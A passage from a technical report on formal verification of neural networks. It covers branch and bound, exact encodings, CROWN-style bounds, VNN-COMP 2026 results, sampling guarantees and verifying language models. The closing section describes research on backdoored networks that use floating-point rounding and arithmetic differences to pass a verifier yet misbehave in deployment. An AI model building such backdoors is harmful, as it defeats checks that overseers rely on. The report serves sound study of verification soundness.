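- If x3 ≥ 0 and x4 < 0, then x7 = x3 ≤ 2.
- If x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0, then x7 = x3 + x4 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

The upper bound is now 2 in every case, which proves that x7 never exceeds 2.5. This procedure is called branch and bound. The cases form a tree, and the verifier stops following a branch as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property. Three cases were enough here, although two signs can combine in four ways. On large networks, nearly all of the saving comes from stopping branches early.

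Splitting also makes the method complete, provided that the verifier accounts for the conditions of each case. Once it has split every unstable ReLU on a branch, the network is exactly linear there, so no relaxation error remains. The procedure eventually finishes because the number of ReLUs is finite, but it may have to check up to 2^n cases for n unstable ReLUs.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the signs of neurons. For the toy network, one cut at x1 = 0.5 is enough. Below the cut, the earlier formula x7 ≤ x1 + 2 gives x7 ≤ 2.5. Above it, x3 and x4 are at least −0.5, so both triangles are thinner and the upper lines give x7 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. Singh and colleagues divided the range of angles in a similar way to prove that a digit classifier tolerates rotations. Splitting the input works well when the region has few dimensions, such as a single angle or the five inputs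 of an ACAS Xu network. When thousands of pixels in an image vary independently, cutting one pixel's range at a time tightens the bounds very little, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

Input splitting repeats the same analysis on many small parts of one network's input region, so it benefits from Scepter's speed. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, input splitting proved 68 properties using Scepter that it could not finish in time using auto_LiRPA.

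### Exact encodings

A different approach describes the network exactly from the start and leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. The solver receives the network's equations, the limits of the region and the condition for a counterexample, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. For the property about x7, the solver checks whether any values satisfy every equation of the toy network with x7 greater than 2.5.

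Without the ReLUs, the problem would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm solves efficiently. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may fall outside some variables' limits, then corrects those values one at a time. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, extends simplex by treating each ReLU's input and output as a pair of variables. During the search, the output variable may temporarily differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

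An easier question about the toy network, whether x7 can reach 1.5, shows how such a search can run:

1. Start with every value at 0. The equations hold, but x7 is too low.
2. Raise x7 to 1.5. To keep x7 = x5 + x6 true, raise x5 to 1.5 as well.
3. Now x5 is 1.5 while its input x3 is 0, so the pair disagrees. Raise x3 to 1.5.
4. To make x1 + x2 equal 1.5, set x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.5. This changes x4 to 0.5.
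5. Now x6 is 0 while its input x4 is 0.5. Raise x6 to 0.5, which brings x7 to 2.

All the equations, limits and ReLUs are now satisfied, so the input (1, 0.5) shows that the answer is yes. The search found it without splitting on a sign. For the original question, whether x7 can exceed 2.5, every repair violates another constraint. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing its pair of variables five times, and then tries the active and inactive cases separately.

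Each split also tightens the limits on other variables, which often settles more ReLUs without further splitting. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. When the limits on a variable contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split responsible. If it has made eight splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of exploring their alternatives. Although 2^300 combinations are possible in principle, Reluplex needed only 23,940 splits in total, or about 570 per network, to prove that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead in a specified range of situations.

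Mixed-integer programming, which Tjeng and colleagues used for the exact counts in the previous section, adds a variable for each unstable ReLU that may only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input x, output y and limits l and u, the encoding is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x. If a = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. The encoding is exact, and any solver for this type of problem can process it. The solver normally begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, because the problem is then linear. Eliminating a from the inequalities leaves exactly the triangle from before, so the solver's first limit on x7 is again 3. It then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, which is the same as splitting on the sign of the ReLU's input.

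The two exact methods and branch and bound therefore explore the same kind of tree but do different work at each case. A mixed-integer solver also benefits from tight limits l and u, because they set the width of each triangle and a neuron they show to be stable needs no extra variable. In the toy network, the input of x9 is never negative, so only three of the four ReLUs need an extra variable.

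General-purpose solvers need adapting to work well on neural networks. Katz and colleagues gave five existing solvers eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, all with counterexamples, and allowed four hours per problem. The best, the commercial solver Gurobi, solved three, and its logs showed that it ran out of time whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Tjeng and colleagues later showed that mixed-integer programming could be competitive if the solver started with tighter limits on the neurons' values.

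### How α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds

Solving a linear program for every case gives good bounds but is slow, and standard linear-program solvers cannot make much use of a GPU. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition according to Ladner and colleagues, obtains comparable bounds by backward substitution alone. It is based on CROWN, which replaces ReLUs with lines much as DeepPoly does. The α and β in its name are two sets of adjustable numbers.

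The α numbers are the slopes of the lower lines. DeepPoly chooses between y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but y ≥ α·x is correct for every α from 0 to 1. A third property of the toy network, that x7 is never less than x1, shows why the values in between are useful. With slopes α3 for x5 and α4 for x6,

x7 − x1 ≥ α3·(x1 + x2) + α4·(x1 − x2) − x1 = (α3 + α4 − 1)·x1 + (α3 − α4)·x2.

If both slopes are 0, the right side is −x1, which can be as low as −1. If both are 1, it is x1, which can also be −1. If one is 0 and the other is 1, it is x2 or −x2. So all four of DeepPoly's options fail. If both slopes are 0.5, the terms cancel and the lower limit is 0, which proves the property without splitting.

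The verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving them in the direction that raises the bound. If it stops too soon, the bound is looser but still correct. PGD also follows a gradient, but it may miss a counterexample if it stops too soon.

The β numbers deal with a problem that splitting creates. Suppose a verifier keeps its slopes at 0 or 1 and tries to prove x7 ≥ x1 by splitting on x3 and x4. The difference x7 − x1 is then exactly linear in each case:

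| Case | x7 − x1 | Lower limit over the whole region | Lower limit within the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | x1 | −1 | 0 |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 < 0 | x2 | −1 | 0 |
| x3 < 0, x4 ≥ 0 | −x2 | −1 | 0 |
| x3 < 0, x4 < 0 | −x1 | −1 | 0 |

Plain backward substitution takes the lowest value over all allowed inputs, including those outside the case, so it gets −1 every time, and there is nothing left to split. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that this makes branch and bound with plain CROWN incomplete unless a linear-programming solver checks the remaining cases.

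Their remedy is to subtract a multiple of the condition itself. Within the first case, x3 and x4 are both at least 0, so subtracting β3·x3 and β4·x4, with β3 and β4 at least 0, can only lower the result. What remains is still a correct lower bound for that case:

x7 − x1 = x1 ≥ x1 − β3·(x1 + x2) − β4·(x1 − x2)

With both multipliers at 0.5, the right side is exactly 0 for every input, so the verifier no longer needs to restrict attention to the case. The other three cases work the same way, with a plus sign for each condition that requires a negative value. In optimisation theory, these numbers are called Lagrange multipliers. The verifier adjusts them along with the slopes by gradient ascent, and as before, the bound is valid wherever it stops. If no input produces a case's combination of signs, raising the multipliers raises the bound without limit, so the verifier discards that case.

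Wang and colleagues proved that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the same triangles and conditions. The method can do better than a standard linear program, which treats l and u as fixed for every neuron. α,β-CROWN can also adjust the slopes and multipliers used to compute those limits, which can make the triangles thinner.

The new method's practical advantage is that it can process many more cases. On 100 properties of one CIFAR-10 network, a verifier that solved a linear program for each case took 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 cases per property on average. The new method, using the same rule for choosing splits, took 226 seconds and about 510,000 cases. The older verifier therefore spent roughly 2.3 seconds on each case, and the new one less than half a millisecond. Part of the difference is hardware, since only the new method ran on a GPU. With a limit of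 one hour per property, the older verifier timed out on 36% of the properties and the new one on 6%.

Another of their experiments shows how much splitting improves on bounds alone. For a small digit classifier with adversarial training, a single pass of bound propagation proved robustness for 1% of 200 images. Adding branch and bound raised this to 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image, while PGD showed that no verifier could have proved more than 76.5%. A far more precise relaxation, based on semidefinite programming, took over 20 hours per image and reached only 43.4%. For this network, computing many quick bounds on small cases worked better than computing one slow bound on the whole region.

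Verifiers can also reduce the error by relaxing several ReLUs together. The triangles allow x5 and x6 to be 1.5 at the same time, which gives the limit of 3. In reality, x5 + x6 never exceeds 2. Adding this inequality to the relaxation would prove x7 ≤ 2.5 without a split. An inequality that removes impossible values like this is called a cutting plane. Ladner and colleagues list cutting planes among the current components of α,β-CROWN, along with mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Finding useful cutting planes takes time, so they supplement splitting rather than replace it.

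For the two properties of x7, the methods compare as follows on the toy network. The true values are 2 and 0.

| Method | Upper limit on x7 | Lower limit on x7 − x1 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1 | Ignore all connections between neurons |
| Zonotopes | 3 | 0 | Fit a ReLU poorly, since they must be symmetric |
| DeepPoly | 3 | −1 | Chooses each lower line once, without regard to the property |
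| CROWN with adjustable α | 3 | 0 | Repeats the substitution many times |
| Linear program with triangles | 3 | 0 | Slow, and hard to run on a GPU |
| Branch and bound with α and β | 2 | 0 | Number of cases can grow exponentially |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | 0 | Same growth, with slower work on each case |

### Choosing what to split

The size of the tree depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first. A good choice tightens the bound in both branches, while a bad one doubles the work without tightening it, and the verifier may then have to repeat the same later splits in both branches.

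The standard rules differ in how long they take to make each choice. BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) tries splitting each of the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, recomputes the bounds and keeps the best split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two levels of trial splits, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most damage.

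In one version of their method, the score of a trial split depends on how many other neurons become stable in its two branches. If *a* neurons become stable in one branch and *b* in the other, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that makes five neurons stable in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that makes nine stable in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to prove the property in both branches, and one easy branch is little help if the other is as hard as before.

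Davis and colleagues tested the idea in two verifiers. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, it raised the number of solved problems on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. On digit classifiers the effect was small, ranging from 3 fewer problems solved to 11 more out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, where FSB already looks one level ahead, problems that needed splitting ran 15% to 24% faster on average, and two more were solved in total. The trial splits also take time, which can slow down easy problems. One easy problem in Marabou went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

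Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, avoid trial splits by finding which neuron's relaxation made the proof fail. In the toy network, the attempt to prove x7 ≤ 2.5 produced the formula x7 ≤ x1 + 2, which is highest at x1 = 1 for any x2. One such point is (1, −1). The relaxation allows x7 to be 3 there, but running the network gives 2, so the point is not a real counterexample. At this point, x4 is 2, where the upper line touches the ReLU and the error is 0. But x3 is 0, where the line is at 1 and the ReLU is at 0. The whole error comes from x5, so the verifier should split on x3.

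The rule multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the bound. It counts only errors in the upper lines, because α,β-CROWN can already improve a lower line by using gradient ascent to change its slope. The limits l and u fix the upper line completely, so only a split or tighter limits can improve it. When Li, Song and Li counted both kinds of error, the average number of cases on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 578 to 43,855 over the problems that both versions solved.

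On a deep CIFAR-10 network, the new rule cut the average number of cases from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8. Nearly all of that reduction came from a few hard problems, since the median with BaBSR was only 1 case, and the average time fell less, from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On a wider network, a few hard problems raised the average from 33,533 cases to 52,884, although the median fell slightly. FSB needed fewer cases on average than BaBSR or the new rule on all four networks tested, but its trial splits take time, and the new rule was faster on the typical problem on every network.

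## How large a network can be verified

Researchers often call a verifier "scalable" and the networks it handles "realistic", usually referring to network size, measured in neurons or parameters (weights and biases). Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the perturbation radius, the number of unstable neurons, the number of inputs that can vary, the kinds of layer and the training method. For example, a verifier may prove within a second that a network is robust at radius 0.001 but run for days without an answer at 0.03.

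### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" given the right evidence, which here is the counterexample. A fast method for any NP-complete question would give a fast method for every question in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

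The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when x2 is 1 and both x1 and x3 are 0. The neuron ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the formula has a solution if some input makes all of them output 0.

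A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however, and setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy any clause. Two more neurons per variable can exclude these values. They are used to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a specification can require it to be 0.

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, includes a benchmark built on this translation. Ladner and colleagues describe its 100 formulas, which have up to 100 variables each. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four verifiers solved all 100 in 2026, so even questions that come from 3-SAT are not always hard. NP-completeness means only that a complete verifier cannot be fast on all networks, unless the common belief about NP is wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, because they may answer "unknown".

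A single counterexample is enough to refute a property, but a proof may have to cover exponentially many cases, and nobody knows of a shorter kind of proof that always works.

The cases multiply as the number of unstable neurons grows, regardless of the number of parameters. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates this effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. If a neuron's input z lies between 0 and 2, for example, the neuron is stable and outputs z. But z also equals 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which uses two unstable neurons. With the triangles from the previous section, a verifier can show only that this expression is at most 1.5 when z is 1, although its true value is 1. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of the benchmark's original and rewritten problems, while a simple verifier that never splits solved 52.

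### From 600 neurons to 53,000

In 2018 Gehr and colleagues showed how much a verifier can gain by giving up completeness. They compared AI2 with Reluplex, which is complete, on fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits. The properties concerned brightening, in which every pixel within δ of full brightness could take any value from its own up to the maximum while the other pixels stayed fixed. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties.

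On networks of up to about 600 neurons, AI2 and Reluplex proved roughly the same properties. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, with an hour allowed per property, AI2 proved 57 of the 60 properties, using up to 64 zonotopes at a time, and Reluplex proved 3. With nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none, although Reluplex did find some counterexamples. When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for a property that AI2 had already proved.

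AI2 also handled two convolutional networks, a type Reluplex did not support. The larger one had 53,000 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the smaller one classified digits. The analysis took up to an hour per property on the larger network and up to a minute and a half on the smaller. On both, AI2 proved every property at the smallest δ and at least one at the largest. On the digit network, boxes proved nothing once δ reached 0.025, while zonotopes still proved 80% of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045.

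These proofs covered large networks but only small regions of possible inputs. Most of an MNIST image is black, so brightening leaves most pixels unchanged, and no pixel could change by more than 0.085. The region is far larger when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.1.

A network with more neurons can have fewer parameters. Judging by the layer sizes that Gehr and colleagues list, the network with 53,000 neurons has only about 113,000 parameters, because convolutional layers reuse their weights. The nine-layer digit network has 1,800 neurons and about 480,000 parameters.

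### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives the best overall picture of what verifiers can do now. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with time limits that normally total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams choose the one with a 24 GB GPU. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which stops large benchmarks from dominating the ranking.

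The regular track, made up of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, had 3,373 problems in 2026. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, a tool that an AI system wrote, came second with 3,108 solved.

One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN with fixed and with adjustable slopes, and stops without an answer if the bounds are too loose. It never splits, and it ran without a GPU. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. In this competition, an ordinary attack was enough for most of the false properties, and splitting and faster bounds helped mainly with proofs.

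Small networks count heavily in these totals. Almost a third of the problems, 1,080, come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share of problems solved falls to 91% and SuperSimple's to 32%.

Verifiers have clearly improved on older problems. The ACAS Xu properties from 2017 originally took between seconds and days to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 of them, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Part of that gain comes from faster hardware. Year-to-year totals are harder to interpret because the problems change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 regular benchmarks, and in 2026 there were 24. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks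 designed to track progress.

A score of 94% also may not match the share of an engineer's questions that verifiers can settle, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its problems to be informative. For a benchmark on electrical power grids, they adjusted the size of the region and the allowed error until PGD could no longer easily find a counterexample. For a benchmark on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. Such selection can make a benchmark harder or easier than everyday use, and the time limits exclude any proof that takes a day.

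### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, which classifies photographs from ImageNet and has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The smallest vision transformers, which are image classifiers with attention layers, have about 70,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties at a radius of 1/255. The table compares these two benchmarks with others from the regular track.

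| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Synthetic "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
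| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

More parameters increase the memory and time a verifier needs, but they don't by themselves make its bounds looser. Most of VGG-16's parameters, about 103 million, belong to one fully connected layer that maps 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs. Backward substitution handles this affine map exactly, however many weights it contains. The errors come from the 4,096 ReLUs that follow.

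The number of inputs that can vary explains other rows. The image generators, some of which contain attention layers, take only five numbers as input, one for the distance to a car and four for the surroundings. Splitting the input region works well with so few inputs, as it does for ACAS Xu.

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence every other. That calculation multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the image, then applies softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. A verifier has to bound the softmax inside attention, although it can ignore one at the end of a network.

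Linear bounds can be looser for a product of two variables than for a ReLU. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on x·y are x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1. When x and y are both 0, each bound gives −1 while the product is 0, so the error is 1. The triangle around a ReLU on the same range is never off by more than 0.5. Splitting the ReLU's range at 0 makes its bounds exact. Splitting both x and y at 0 only reduces the product's worst error to 0.25, and no finite number of splits eliminates the error, because the product is still curved in each piece.

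The transformer benchmark uses two simplified networks because verification would otherwise be infeasible. They have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their normalisation step is easier to bound than the usual one. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The gap between the two success rates partly reflects how the designers chose the problems. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer properties allow every pixel to change. The transformer benchmark also leaves out images that a simple CROWN-style analysis could prove and images on which PGD found an adversarial example. The second exclusion makes false proofs hard to detect, so the benchmark can't be used to confirm the proofs that another entrant, ACT, reported for all 200 properties.

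### Training networks to be easy to verify

Designers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example, whereas certified training uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the error over the whole region around each example, and reduces that bound. The resulting weights keep these bounds tight and leave fewer neurons unstable.

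Most methods use plain intervals for this purpose, because they are cheap to compute for millions of examples. But intervals are also very loose, so a network that keeps them narrow everywhere loses a lot of accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP compromises by minimising a weighted mixture of the interval limit and the error under attack. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained in this way, based on 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

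| Images and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Ordinary training takes good networks above 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, a change a person would barely notice, certifiable training therefore lowers accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points and still yields proofs for only about a third of the images. Some of the loss comes from making the network robust, since adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy too, and some comes from keeping the intervals narrow.

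Making the network larger doesn't reliably improve certified accuracy. At 2/255, a wider version classified 85.37% of unaltered images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, partly because α,β-CROWN timed out on 14% of the images. These are among the best certified classifiers, and few companies would deploy a classifier with 57% accuracy on ten classes.

### Guarantees from sampling

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's size or layers. It only needs to run the network, f, which it uses to build a new classifier, g. To classify an image, g runs f on many copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and outputs the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

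Suppose that f labels a share p of the noisy copies of an image "panda", where p is above one half. Then g's answer is "panda" for every image within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from the original. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance means straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

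The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r. The share of "panda" labels falls fastest if f has a flat boundary between "panda" and everything else, at right angles to the movement. In that worst case, the new share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the safe distance is about 1.16. At a distance of 1, at least 63% of the noisy copies would still get the label "panda".

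This distance isn't comparable with the radii in the rest of this report, which limit the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by ε moves the image by √3072 · ε, or about 55ε, so a distance of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per number. For VGG-16's input of 150,528 numbers, the same distance covers less than 1/255 per number. The guarantee works for a network of any size, but it weakens against changes to every pixel as the images get larger.

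The guarantee is probabilistic because p has to be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the distance rises only to about 1.9. More noise would increase it further, but σ = 0.5 is already half of the full range from black to white, and f must classify images correctly despite that noise. Designers therefore normally train f on noisy images, which reduces its accuracy somewhat. The guarantee covers only g, so it doesn't apply to a product that runs f once per image.

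Conformal methods also rely on sampling. A tester runs the network on n random inputs and measures how far each output strays from a reference value. If another input comes from the same source, the probability that its output strays no further than the largest deviation so far is at least n/(n + 1). A sample of 999 inputs therefore gives a 99.9% guarantee, whatever the network's size. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer this option alongside their exact methods. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV's conformal option scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees. Like other guarantees from random sampling, these apply to inputs that arise by chance and not to attacks.

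### Language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Verifiers usually define the input region as a set of embeddings close to those of the original text, because embeddings, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

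The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid most of the difficulty because the verifier analyses only a small network with two layers. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the proofs don't cover that model. One of the two classifiers recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Each input region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of many rephrasings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the robustness properties defined on these boxes and refuted 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

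Proofs about whole language models exist only for small ones. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes an early experiment with a model that predicts text one character at a time. The verifier let the embedding of one earlier character vary in 16 directions and computed a safe radius, within which the prediction provably stays the same. It still proved safe radii between 0.042 and 0.115 when that character was 1,024 places back. A faster method, which carried its errors forward as plain intervals, could not prove any safe radius when the character was 128 or more places back. The faster method took 3 seconds, and the first took 135.

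However, PGD found no way to change the prediction within a radius of 10 when the character was at least eight places back. The proved radius is roughly a hundred times smaller. PGD can miss counterexamples, but a gap of that size suggests the bounds are very loose. The experiment also used only six samples.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends verification to larger networks. It applies a zonotope-based method to BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters that judges whether a film review is positive, and to the complete GPT-2 model, which has 124 million. For GPT-2, the property to verify is that the top-scoring next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, too many for the method to track in detail, so it computes precise shapes for only some of the scores. The tests covered 50 texts at each of three radii, and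 searches found no counterexample to any certified result. This supports the method's soundness but doesn't measure how large a change GPT-2 can tolerate.

Replacing a word with a synonym moves an embedding much further than these small changes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, built regions that contain the synonyms of each word in a sentence. They concluded that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model on such regions, so they verified single layers of GPT-2 instead. Researchers who want to understand a language model often replace part of it with a simpler network with interpretable neurons, and Ladner and Althoff measured how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's within the region. For an early layer, they proved that no output value differs by more than 1. The proved differences were larger in later layers, but attacks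 also found larger actual differences there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

They got a region for each layer by running the model on many altered sentences and enclosing the values that appeared there. The proofs therefore cover the values between those observed, but not everything the original input region could produce at that layer. Some stronger robustness properties would be false, so no verifier could prove them. For example, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time.

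Verifying a property of the next token also does not verify a property of the whole answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which develops guarantees against tampering with training data, points out that changing one token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. A verifier would have to follow every possible continuation. Local robustness is also the wrong specification for most generated text, since it treats any different word as a failure, even if the meaning is unchanged. A useful specification would have to define a harmful answer, which is much harder than specifying a class label.

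Memory is another obstacle because bound propagation normally needs the network's weights and its own matrices of coefficients to fit on a single GPU. One of the two methods in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits both the weights and the coefficients between two GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. On deeper networks, though, it has to use plain intervals for some neurons, and on a six-layer digit classifier the final bounds were off by more than 700.

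The second method stores half of the weights on each GPU and reassembles one layer at a time. It produces exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduces peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 classifier. They also found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so splitting the weights does not remove the main bottleneck. They did not test language models. The team behind NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, is working on ZonoGPT, a family of shapes specifically for GPT models.

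Some open-weight language models released since 2025 have about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in these experiments. At four bytes each, the weights would take 4,000 gigabytes, or the memory of more than 160 of the GPUs used in the competition. Adding GPUs would solve the storage problem, but the bounds would still get looser with every additional attention layer.

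## When a verifier's answer can be trusted

A "refuted" answer can be checked by running the network on the counterexample that comes with it, but a "proved" answer has no such check and can be wrong for three reasons. The verifier may have a bug, the proof may hold for exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones, or the network in the finished product may differ from the one the verifier analysed.

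### Rounding errors

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only even ones, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216.

Suppose that, for some input, a classifier's margin for A over B is

16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 1.

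The exact value is 1, so the answer should be A. A computer that works from left to right loses both of the added 1s to rounding, gets −1 and outputs B. A computer that adds the two 1s together first gets 2, then 16,777,218, which the format can represent exactly, and finally the correct margin of 1.

Few networks contain numbers this large, but rounding errors scale with the numbers involved. The same thing happens with 1 in place of 16,777,216 and about 0.00000006 in place of each 1. An error that small can change the label only for an input extremely close to the decision boundary.

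A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. Szász (2025) shows why even this may not be enough, using the 64-bit version of the example, where the critical number is 2^53. For (2^53 + 1) + 1, the limits are 2^53 and 2^53 + 4, which contain both the exact sum, 2^53 + 2, and the computed one, 2^53. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, every step is exact, so both limits are 2^53 + 2. If the verifier adds in this second order and the deployed machine in the first, the machine's result falls outside the verifier's limits. CPUs and GPUs can add in different orders, so a sound verifier would need the deployed machine's order of addition.

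Many verifiers do not take even the first precaution. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that their counterexamples lie near synthetic inputs rather than test-set images. Its own attack found adversarial examples for unaltered test images, inside the radius certified as safe. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between verifiers' soundness in theory and in practice.

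The danger is greater when the person who supplies the network wants the verifier to give a wrong answer. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to build networks that were far less robust than a complete verifier reported. They also hid a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the network's behaviour, which the verifier did not detect. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

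Szász and two colleagues later built backdoors that respond to the machine running the network. For example, a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Later layers can multiply that difference until it controls the answer, so the network behaves well when verified but badly in a product that uses different arithmetic. Other backdoors detect the order in which the machine adds numbers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

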